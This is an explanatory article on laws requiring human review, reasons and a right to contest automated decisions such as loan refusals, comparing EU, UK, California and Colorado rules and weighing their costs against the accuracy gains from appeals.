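# How human-review rules and the right to contest affect the development of automated decision systems

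## What do human-review and contestation rules require?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, using either fixed rules or a model learned from data. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to screen job applications, and public agencies use them to award benefits. Since the 1970s, legislators have passed laws that keep people involved in these decisions. Some laws require a person to examine the case before the outcome takes effect. Others allow the decision to be automated but give the affected person a right to contest it, which means to challenge it and have the challenge considered. Many also require the organisation to state its reasons. Part of the burden of these laws falls on developers, who may have to produce explanations, add screens for a reviewer or give up a model that nobody can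 explain. Businesses, regulators and researchers disagree about whether the laws slow the development of these systems and whether they make decisions more or less accurate.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000. The lender's model calculates a score from her income, length of employment and credit file, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 600. She scores 570. Nobody at the lender knows that her file contains a missed payment belonging to someone else with the same name. Without it, she would have scored 625.

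When a rule requires review before the decision, a loan officer looks at the application and the score before any letter goes out. The officer can approve, refuse or ask for more papers. But the officer has the same file the model used, including the false entry, and has to get through every case the rule covers, most of which the model has probably got right. The officer won't catch the mistake unless something looks odd or they call the applicant.

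When review happens only on request, the applicant receives the refusal within seconds, and it stands unless she objects. If she does, the reviewer also has her own account of what went wrong, which the model never had. Review on request also reduces the workload. A lender that refuses 40,000 people a year must examine 40,000 files if a human has to see each refusal first, but only 800 if one in fifty refused applicants asks for a second look. The other 39,200 get no human review, and some of them will have had a good case.

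A duty to give reasons need not involve a human reviewer. Her letter gives a missed payment in March as the main reason for the refusal. Lenders often derive such a statement, known as a reason code, from the factors that lowered the person's score. She sees at once that the payment is not hers and asks for a correction. Without the reason she would have to guess what to dispute, so review on request is much more useful to her when the refusal comes with one. Most of the laws below combine reasons with review on request.

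### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It applies only when three conditions are all met, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

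The rules apply only if there is a decision. Refusing a loan is plainly a decision. A credit bureau's score can also count as one if the lender draws strongly on it, as the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA.

The article applies only to solely automated decisions, and most disputes are about the word "solely". In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that issued guidance at the time, said that a decision falls outside the article only if human involvement is meaningful, "not a token review". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" on every score without reading it, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow this.

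Finally, the effect must be legal or similarly significant. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of the vaguer second category: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment by computer without human intervention.

The loan decision meets all three conditions if the letter goes out with no human involved. The lender may then decide this way only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. A solely automated decision may use data on health, ethnicity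 and other sensitive categories only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

Article 22 therefore contains both kinds of review. By default, a human must take part before the decision, but an exception allows review on request instead. A lender can either have a competent officer take part before each decision or automate the decision and staff an appeals desk.

How strongly the article binds depends on the interpretation of its first paragraph, which is disputed. The Working Party read it as a prohibition, so a lender needs an exception before using the system. Others read it as a right that the applicant has to invoke, so the lender may automate decisions until an applicant objects.

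The duty to give reasons comes from Articles 13 to 15 of the regulation, which require organisations to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025, the EU's highest court interpreted this to mean the procedure and principles actually applied to the person.

These rules go back to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive broadened this into a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The GDPR kept that right, which now covers credit models, and added explicit references to profiling.

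In November 2025 the European Commission tried to rewrite the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as intended to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposed text dropped the language of a right and listed the situations in which an organisation may take solely automated decisions. It also added that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This addition would have mattered a good deal to lenders, because it would have ruled out the argument, currently open to regulators, that automation is unnecessary when a lender's own staff could have read the file.

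The member states seem to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22 early. They discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that had opposed the Commission's plan, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes appeared to be gone from the Council's first draft. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Two reports on that position, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), concentrate on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies and do not mention Article 22. This omission is consistent with a deletion but does not prove one. Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its own position in February, and the three-way negotiations can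 begin only after that. For now, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

### The AI Act and the British reversal

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two further duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including software that scores individuals' creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. These people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 14 does not require a human to examine each credit case, and it gives the refused applicant no right to invoke. Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation, from the organisation that used the system, of the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not to have the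 decision changed.

Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for free-standing systems such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for systems built into products. The proposal kept the original date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter, even though that article covers only decisions made with high-risk systems. Parliament approved the simplification of the Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

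The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Article 22 by replacing it in the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The EU text prohibits significant decisions made solely by machine, with some exceptions, whereas the UK text generally permits them if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender can therefore refuse a loan by machine without first finding an exception, but it must provide human review if the applicant asks. The older restrictions still apply where the decision relies on sensitive data. The new articles also write the Working Party's interpretation into law by defining a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

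### California and Colorado

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares two American states' rules, which both take effect on 1 January 2027 but treat the human reviewer quite differently.

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in 2025. They cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. They apply when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must understand what the output means, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The rules do not apply if the reviewer meets this test. Otherwise, the business must either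 let people opt out of the automated process in advance or offer them an appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the result. Some admission and hiring tools are exempt from this requirement if they assess only the ability to perform and do not unlawfully discriminate.

Colorado's law on automated decisions can apply even when a human makes the final decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers technology whose output helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, if that output materially influences the result. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 law that never took effect. It applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. A refused applicant must receive a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days. The applicant can correct false data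 and ask for meaningful human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable" (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law and, until 2030, must first give an organisation 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

The statute leaves much of the detail to the Colorado Department of Law. The department's first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, describes the reviewer's work in more detail than any of the other texts. Where feasible, the reviewer must be independent of whoever made the original decision. No automated system may assist the reviewer. The organisation must answer within 45 days, with reasons specific to the evidence, and must suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where it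 can. It must also record whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, and why. A developer would need such records to learn from mistakes, but the duty to keep them falls on the organisation that used the system.

Two worked examples in the draft show how much "review" can vary. In one, a landlord declines to renew a tenant's lease because the system counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. Running the system again would repeat the error, so the reviewer has to weigh the tenant's new evidence. The draft presumes that such a review is commercially reasonable because housing is a basic need. In the other, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the till and the system rejects the application. The reviewer only has to check that the system worked as intended and that the shopper's credit score is below the card's threshold before confirming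 the refusal.

The second kind of review would do little to help the woman whose file contained a stranger's missed payment, because the system that scored her also worked as intended and her score really was below the threshold. She would be helped by a separate provision that requires an organisation that corrects false data to run the decision again with the corrected record if she asks, but she can use it only if she learns what was in the file.

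The Department revised the draft rules on 6 October, and objections since then have come from both sides. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that the rules on human review go beyond the statute, which the Chamber says requires only a trained person with authority to override. The Chamber objects more sharply to the revised draft's presumption that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at the output and the outcome matches it. It argues that the presumption also covers reviewers who reached the same conclusion independently, so the rule "penalizes accuracy" and removes a reason to have human reviewers at all.

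The objection has some merit. If a model and a reviewer are each right in 95% of cases and their errors are unrelated, they will agree about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905), while a reviewer who rubber-stamps everything will agree every time. Agreement in a single case is therefore very weak evidence about whether the review was genuine, though the agreement rate over a thousand cases is stronger evidence. But the revised draft also lets an organisation rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, as the Chamber acknowledges, which answers much of the objection for organisations that keep records.

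Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, argued instead for more specific explanations, in a comment that Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the system found four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, she can question the record, the way the employer applied the criterion, or the inference drawn from it. Written comments closed on 26 October unless the hearing continued past that day, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for adopting the rules. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final text and the first obligations.

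| Law | Role of the human | What the affected person can demand | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Takes part before the decision, unless contract, law or consent allows automation | Human intervention, a hearing for their view, a right to contest | In force since May 2018; amendment under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to oversee and override the system | Nothing directly | First due August 2026; Commission proposed December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring |
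| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None required | An explanation | First due August 2026; tied to the high-risk list |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Reviews on request | Information, human intervention, a right to contest | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California regulations | Takes part before the decision, or hears appeals | An opt-out or a human appeal | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado statute | Reviews on request, where commercially reasonable | Reasons, correction, human review | Applies from 1 January 2027; final rules due by then |

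The EU guidance, the Californian test and the Colorado statute largely agree on what makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful. The reviewer needs authority to change the outcome, enough knowledge to understand the system's output, and relevant information beyond that output. The Colorado statute also requires that the reviewer not default to the output. These conditions all concern procedure and don't depend on whether review makes decisions right more often, so an organisation can meet all of them with reviewers who make its decisions worse.

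### Development and accuracy

"Development" here covers the invention of new systems, the cost of building them, and the time before an organisation can use them. It also covers the choice of model, the data developers collect, and how often they update a system once it is running. A rule could change the kind of model developers use without changing the number of new systems, or speed up the first launch but slow every later update.

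"Accuracy" can mean how often the model's output is right before review, or how often the final decision is right after any review. The two can differ when reviewers override the model, meaning they make a decision that departs from its output. Suppose a model decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers override 60 of its decisions, correcting 40 errors and turning 20 correct decisions into mistakes. This leaves 80 errors (100 − 40 + 20), so final accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, while the model's own accuracy stays at 90%. If reviewers had instead corrected 20 errors and introduced 40, final accuracy would have fallen to 88%. The model itself improves only if someone reports the overrides to the developers, who then change the data or the design.

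With loans, it is also hard to know what counts as an error. The right decision depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe if the applicant never got the loan. Researchers call the resulting gap in the training data "selective labels". Errors in benefit decisions are easier to identify because the law usually determines the right answer, and a tribunal can find it.

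A review rule could affect the development and accuracy of automated decision systems in six ways. Reviewers, records and explanations require money and staff time, which can delay a system or make it not worth building. People who contest decisions provide facts that the model lacked, which developers can use to find faults in the data or the design. A duty to explain decisions may push developers towards simpler models, which may or may not predict worse. Once mistakes become visible and expensive to defend, developers have an incentive to prevent them before launch. Organisations may instead avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer or keeping the decision outside its scope. People may also be more willing to accept a system whose decisions they can challenge, which would help developers find users for it.

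## How might these rules slow the development of decision algorithms?

These rules might slow development most directly by making the algorithms more expensive to use. A lender pays for a scoring model largely so that its staff can stop reading every application, and a rule that requires them to review applications reduces the saving. If too little is left, the lender won't buy the model and developers have less reason to build it.

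### The Center for Data Innovation's case

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank within the American Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made this argument before the GDPR took effect. ITIF's *Comments to the EU’s Article 29 Working Party* (2017) objected to draft guidance under which a reviewer would have to consider "all the available input and output data". Four months later, *The Impact of the EU’s New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018) set out the centre's full case, calling the right to human review "essentially a tax" on systems whose calculations would be impractical for a person to do.

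In Wallace and Castro's account, human review costs more as models become more sophisticated. A loan officer can check a scorecard with twelve inputs and fixed weights on a calculator, but checking a model that combines 2,000 inputs in ways nobody wrote down requires a specialist and takes much longer. Because the reviewer has to consider all the data, every added input lengthens the review, even if it barely improves the prediction. Wallace and Castro expected companies to respond by using less data and simpler models, or by giving up on AI where it mattered less to their business. *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR To Remain Competitive*, a later paper by Chivot and Castro, added that companies must also pay to maintain a manual process they can offer at scale to anyone who rejects the automated one.

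Legal risk may also slow development. The GDPR's maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater. The flat amount is greater for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a lender that turns over €10 million a year could in theory be fined twice its annual turnover. Wallace and Castro expected the risk of such fines to lead many companies to follow the strictest reading of an unclear rule.

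The centre also complained of a double standard, because Article 22 covers a lender that uses a tested model but not one whose officers refuse people on instinct. Yet an auditor can run the model on 10,000 old applications and compare the refusal rates of different groups, but can't do the same with a loan officer's judgement. Wallace and Castro wanted the EU to abolish the right to human review and to match safeguards to the seriousness of the decision, whether a person or an algorithm makes it.

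How far this argument holds depends on what the reviewer does. Retracing a model's arithmetic takes more work as the model gets more complex. But the woman whose file contained a stranger's missed payment needs someone to look at her bank statement, which takes the same few minutes whether the model has twelve inputs or 2,000. Wallace and Castro made their prediction two months before the regulation applied, so they had no data on how companies would respond. Researchers have since looked for the effect in patents and company records.

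### What review costs a lender

A hypothetical lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, refuses 30,000 people and pays €20 in staff time for each review. The figures in this example are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

| Cases the lender must review | Reviews a year | Cost per review | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 100,000 | €20 | €2,000,000 |
| Every refusal | 30,000 | €20 | €600,000 |
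| Refusals that people contest (2%) | 600 | €20 | €12,000 |
| Refusals that people contest (10%) | 3,000 | €20 | €60,000 |
| Refusals that people contest (10%), with longer reviews | 3,000 | €100 | €300,000 |

The timing of the review matters most. Reviewing every decision before it is made costs 167 times as much as reviewing only the 2% of refusals that people contest. If deciding a case by hand costs €20, the same as reviewing one, then review before the decision saves no labour costs, which is the critics' point. The lender can recover some of the saving by having reviewers spend less time on each file, but this brings the review closer to a token one. The lender also can no longer answer applicants within seconds.

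The cost of review on request depends on how many people object and how long each objection takes to review. More people will object if they get a clear reason and a simple form than if they get a vague letter with a postal address, and free software that drafts objections could add many more. Even if every refused applicant objected, reviews at €20 each would cost €600,000, less than a third of the cost of reviewing everything. However, €20 may be too little if the reviewer has to read new evidence and write a specific answer.

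In the same example, the extra cost of reviewing a complex model's decisions could change a developer's plans, depending on how many the lender must review. Suppose a more complex model raises the cost of a review from €20 to €100. That adds €8 million a year if the lender reviews every decision, and €48,000 if it reviews only the 600 objections. Now suppose the lender makes 70,000 loans of €8,000 each, €560 million in all, and the complex model cuts losses by 0.1% of that sum, or €560,000. The lender would keep the complex model if it had to review only objections, but drop it if it had to review every decision.

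Fixed costs, by contrast, hardly depend on the number of decisions. The lender has to log what the system did, train reviewers, set up a channel for complaints and pay for legal advice. If this costs €50,000 a year, it adds 50 cents to each of the large lender's 100,000 decisions. A small lender with 2,000 applications pays €25 for each one, more than the €20 it would spend on having a person decide. If deciding by hand avoids the fixed costs, any lender with fewer than about 2,500 applications a year does better without the model. For small firms, at least, this is the outcome that Wallace and Castro feared. A software supplier can reduce the fixed costs by building the logs and forms once and selling them to hundreds of lenders, but each lender still needs its own trained reviewer.

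### California's estimates

Official figures for these costs are scarce. California's are the most detailed, because state law requires an economic assessment of any major regulation. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the first draft of the state's rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $835 million in the first year.

The cost estimate assumes that a software developer would work on compliance for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour, which comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business. Because it was unclear how many businesses the rules would cover, the estimate averages the results for a quarter, half and all of the 52,326 companies subject to the state's privacy law. It puts costs in later years at 15% to 30% of the first year's, or $125 million to $250 million annually.

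The hours are the weak point of the estimate because Behnke and colleagues derived them from their own reading of the rules and from what industry experts had told them about two other parts of the package, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. They also included only the cost of developers' time for building notices, opt-outs and access requests. They left out the wages of people who hear appeals, the cost at the centre of Wallace and Castro's argument. The 60 days still give a rough idea of the delay, which is about three months of part-time work for one developer, much of it on systems the company already has for other privacy requests.

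Business groups thought the whole cost estimate was far too low. A report released by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called the costs "seriously understated", in part because the official count of affected businesses was too small. It also noted that the estimate left out changes in how companies and consumers behave. A company abandoning a planned system would be one such change. The California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the method but questioned the forecasts for the wider economy. For instance, it asked why investment in the state would fall by 5.5% in 2027 and then be almost 36% higher by 2036.

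The regulator then narrowed the rules to significant decisions made without real human involvement. According to the National Law Review (2025), the regulator expected the May 2025 revision of the full package to cut businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64%. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* puts the cost of the whole package at $4.835 billion over ten years, down from $9.725 billion. The automated-decision rules account for $447.7 million of that, or 9%, and cybersecurity audits for 71%.

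Nearly all of the fall in the automated-decision cost estimate seems to come from covering fewer businesses. The agency now expects the rules to cover 5,233 companies, down from an average of about 30,500 across the first assessment's three scenarios. The new total works out to roughly $86,000 per company over ten years, compared with $64,000 to $101,000 in the first assessment. Companies that are still covered should therefore expect to pay about as much as before. The savings go to companies that are no longer covered, including those with a person genuinely involved in each decision.

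An $86,000 cost spread over ten years is about $8,600 a year. At that fixed cost (and treating a dollar as a euro), the small lender in the example would need only about 430 applications a year for automation to break even, instead of 2,500. The agency's estimates still support the point about small firms. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* of August 2025 gives ongoing costs for the full package of $16,377 a year for a small business and $20,431 for a typical one, so the small business pays four-fifths as much out of a much smaller income.

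### Who makes the argument now

Critics of the Californian rules still make much the same case. Scholars at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2025) warned that the rules' broad scope could stifle innovation, especially in small and medium-sized businesses. CalChamber attacked the regulator's "paper-thin economic analysis" and the job losses it forecast. The forecast, a loss of 92,000 jobs in 2028 followed by a gain of 358,000 by 2037, covers the whole package of rules. The automated-decision rules make up less than a tenth of the package's cost, so they can explain only a small part of the losses.

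Governments have made a milder version of this argument. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), said that complex data law kept firms from making full use of data, and expected companies that use AI to save on compliance. Its best estimate of the Act's net benefit, £10.6 billion over ten years, also covers digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes, so it is weak evidence about the effects of human review. The European Commission wanted its proposed changes to the GDPR to boost innovation and make compliance easier, according to the European Parliament's summary. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) described the change to Article 22 as clarifying when a contract makes automation necessary. EDRi (2026) said the change would turn a prohibition into a permission with conditions, and objected that this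 would give companies much more discretion.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), bases its argument more on uncertainty than on the cost of reviewers. Its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a survey in which 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance among the top barriers to adopting AI. The survey asked about compliance in general, so it doesn't show how many firms had human review in mind. Uncertainty is also a reason to write a clearer rule, which the ICO is trying to do. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the ICO opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

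According to the ICO's figures, 1% of businesses that handled digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, before Britain relaxed its law. Among large ones, 10% did. In financial services, 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures could reflect the old rule's limits on machines deciding alone, or banks' own reasons for keeping people involved, such as the cost of a bad loan. The ICO also notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" because a person still plays some part.

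Britain also kept review on request, which is the cheaper form. For the lender, the government removed the possible €2 million cost and kept the €12,000 one. A lender that could already rely on the contract exception gains little from this. The change matters more to an organisation that had no exception and so had to have a person review every decision.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

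Cost is only half of the critics' case. Even if review were free, it would be a poor safeguard if people decide worse than the machine they are checking. In 2020 the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asked what could justify giving people a right to a human decision in the first place. He considered four possible grounds:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population;
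- people might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons;
- a machine might fail to reason or to treat each person as an individual;
- automated decisions might harm society more widely.

Huq concluded that none of them supports a general right. He would instead limit machines to the decisions they are technically able to make, which are those that come in large numbers and leave enough historical data to learn from, such as hiring, welfare and bail. Within those limits, he argued, a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people can enforce in court usually serves them better.

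He also doubted that the line between human and machine decisions is as sharp as the right assumes. People choose the training data and the outcome the model predicts long before anyone applies. A right to a human decision is therefore a right to have a person involved at the end of the process as well as at the beginning.

One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan, where a machine-learning tool was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement and found far fewer. The example shows what can happen when people replace a good model, but it is weaker evidence about review on request, where the model stays in place and people look again at a few of its decisions.

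Huq's proposal would move a developer's money from reviewers to testing, which can help people who would never have complained. If a fault in matching names to credit files spoils 500 of the lender's 100,000 decisions, repairing it helps all 500 people, whereas a review helps only the person who asked for it unless someone reports the fault to the developers.

But calibration, in its usual statistical sense, is a property of groups. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk of default do default. The woman with the stranger's missed payment could be one of the other 90%, refused by a model that passes every calibration test. To protect her, the right would have to cover the accuracy of her data as well as the model's predictions, and she would need a way to raise the error. Huq retells an example of this difficulty from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math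 Destruction*. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result.

A related objection is that reviewers bring back the inconsistency that automation removed. A fixed model gives identical files the same score, and the ICO lists greater consistency as a benefit of automated decisions. If one officer overturns 30% of contested refusals and another overturns 10% of similar ones, an applicant's chances depend on which officer reviews the file.

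With review on request, though, this variation affects only the 600 contested cases out of 100,000, and all of those applicants had already been refused. Consistency is also less useful when the model is wrong, because it will make the same mistake about everyone with the same kind of file. Experiments are needed to find out whether inconsistent reviewers still improve the average decision.

### The cost of wrong decisions

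Defenders of review respond to the cost argument by saying that few people appeal. If the 2% in the example is realistic, the running cost is trivial for a large lender. However, a low appeal rate also limits what the rule can achieve. If lawmakers make contesting easier so that the right protects more people, they will also make review more expensive.

The other reply is that the critics count the rules' costs but not their benefits. When the UK's Act was still a bill, the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, asked in *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* how much privacy, security and dignity the public would lose in return for the promised billions. It put no figure on that loss, and neither did California. The state's $282 billion in estimated benefits comes entirely from avoided cybercrime, which the agency attributes to the audit and risk-assessment rules.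 The automated-decision rules therefore have a cost of $447.7 million and no measured benefit, but the missing measurement is no reason to think the benefit is zero.

The lender's example can show how large the missing side might be. Suppose reviewers reverse 150 of the 600 contested refusals, a repaid loan earns the lender €400, and a default costs it €4,000. If all 150 borrowers repay, the lender earns €60,000 and spends €12,000 on reviewers' time. It still comes out slightly ahead if ten default, but loses money if eleven do. Whether review is profitable for the lender therefore depends heavily on how well its reviewers judge who will repay.

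Applicants also gain from the reviews. Suppose that without them, each of the 150 would have borrowed €8,000 elsewhere for three years at 18% interest instead of 8%. Each would have paid about €1,400 more, for a total of about €210,000, more than seventeen times the cost of the reviews. None of that money appears in the lender's accounts, so a lender that considers only its own costs will review too little. A benefits office has even less incentive to review, because a wrongful refusal counts as a saving in its budget unless the claimant appeals and wins.

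## How might overrides and appeals make algorithms more accurate?

The lender's accounts also leave out what its developers could learn from the reviews. A reversed refusal may reveal a false entry in a credit file, a software fault that affects hundreds of other applicants, or a kind of borrower whom the model wrongly rates as risky.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that the United States should let individuals contest automated decisions. American proposals at the time mostly regulated whole systems before anyone used them. They also wanted an individual right modelled on due process, the legal tradition that requires an authority to tell people about a decision and hear their objections. Kaminski and Urban classified such rights by how precisely the law specifies what must happen, and by whether it sets only a procedure or also what the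 person is entitled to. Suppose a loan applicant writes to a lender to dispute a missed payment on her file. The lender can satisfy a purely procedural right by answering her letter. If she has a substantive right to a correct file, the lender must find out whether the missed payment was hers, and its developers can use the answer.

An applicant can immediately see that a record describes the wrong person, which the testing Huq prefers won't reveal. However, Kaminski and Urban were arguing about what people deserve, which leaves open whether models improve when people object. Review could improve models by correcting input data, exposing faults that affect many people, or producing outcome data on people the model would have refused.

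### Wrong data and repeated faults

Correcting the woman's file gets her the loan but doesn't change the model. If the reviewer instead approves the loan without deleting the stranger's missed payment, and she repays, her file will show someone who missed a payment and then repaid. Developers will include that file the next time they train the model on the lender's records. With enough such files, the model will give missed payments too little weight. An override can make the training data worse unless somebody also corrects the record.

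Reviewers can sometimes make up for a wrong input without the affected person's help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a period when a fault showed wrong risk scores to call workers screening reports of child maltreatment. The workers' decisions matched the correctly calculated scores better than those they saw, which suggests that the workers were using information from the call or other records.

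Automated decisions can be wrong for reasons other than an incorrect entry in one person's file. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) list several in *Challenging the Machine*, which makes recommendations for US government systems after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. The training data may be inaccurate, biased or irrelevant, the software may not reflect the law it is supposed to apply, or an official may misread an unclear recommendation. A system that works with probabilities will also get some cases wrong even when everyone does their job perfectly. If a fault recurs across cases, a challenge to a single decision can expose it.

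Whether anyone notices a fault depends partly on how many people complain. If all 500 of the lender's decisions spoiled by the fault in matching names to credit files were refusals, and 2% of those people objected, the lender would receive ten complaints about somebody else's missed payment, scattered among 600 objections a year. Each of the six officers would see one or two and could reasonably treat them as one-offs. The pattern would appear only if the officers recorded the cause of each reversal in a form that someone could sort. Ten complaints would then be enough to point to the matching software, and repairing it would help the other 490 people too.

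Landau and colleagues advise agencies to watch the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may mean that a system needs redesigning or retiring. The number alone is hard to interpret because it also depends on how easy it is to object, so a bad system could draw few challenges if objecting is difficult. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter account of the same workshop, mentions a participant with severe physical disabilities who described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments of need.

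People also object only to decisions that go against them, so nobody contests a loan they shouldn't have been given. This is less of a problem for lenders, because mistaken approvals show up as defaults and objections provide some of the missing information about mistaken refusals. A benefits office that relied on appeals alone would learn about underpayments but almost never about overpayments.

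### Shavell's theory of appeals

A lender might wait for people to object, rather than examine refusals itself, for the same reasons that courts rely on appeals. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Steven Shavell (1995) argued that appeals let society use what litigants know about mistakes, and do so cheaply because the higher court hears only some of the cases. This is why the disappointed party, rather than the court, starts an appeal, and why appeals can be a better use of money than more careful trials.

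The condition for this to work is simple, and Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) states it in one line. Let R<sub>c</sub> be what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the decision was wrong, R<sub>n</sub> what they can expect to gain if it was right, and c what the appeal costs them. If

R<sub>c</sub> > c > R<sub>n</sub>,

then people appeal when the decision was wrong and otherwise don't bother.

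In the loan example, a reversal saves the applicant about €1,400 in interest. Suppose a wrongly refused applicant has a 70% chance of winning and a rightly refused one has a 5% chance, so their expected gains from objecting are €980 and €70. If finding the papers and writing the letter takes effort worth €100, only wrongly refused applicants will object, and the lender's reviewers will spend their time on real errors. If a one-click form cuts the effort to €20, everyone objects. Shavell's remedy is a fee, here €80, which would again deter the rightly refused applicants. If the applicant needs a lawyer for €1,200, nobody objects, and the remedy is a subsidy. Lenders in Europe generally can't charge such a fee, because the GDPR makes these rights free of charge.

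This assumes that applicants know whether they were wronged. Suppose that one refusal in fifty is wrong and the letter gives no reason. Each applicant's expected gain from objecting is then the average of the two cases, about €88 (0.02 × €980 + 0.98 × €70). That is less than the €100 of effort, so nobody objects, including the people who would have won. If the letter cites a missed payment in March, a woman who never missed one can tell that the refusal was wrong and that objecting is worth the effort. In Shavell's terms, the duty to give reasons allows appeals to detect errors at low cost.

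Real appeals separate wrong decisions from correct ones less well than appeals in the model do. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. He gives two reasons why people's incentives to appeal differ from society's. Appellants don't pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they appeal too often. But they may also gain nothing from a reversal's wider effects, and then they appeal too rarely. The second reason applies to the applicant with the mismatched file, who weighs her loan against the afternoon she would spend appealing and doesn't consider the 490 other people.

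When the appellant is unsure, Shavell recommends a cheap preliminary review. In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so an appeal is worth holding only if it has at least a 40% chance of success. A preliminary review costs $20,000 and separates cases with a 90% chance from those with a 10% chance. On his figures, this makes it worth reviewing cases with an initial chance of only about 23%. A lender could similarly have a clerk spend five minutes on each objection and pass on those that include a document or name a specific entry.

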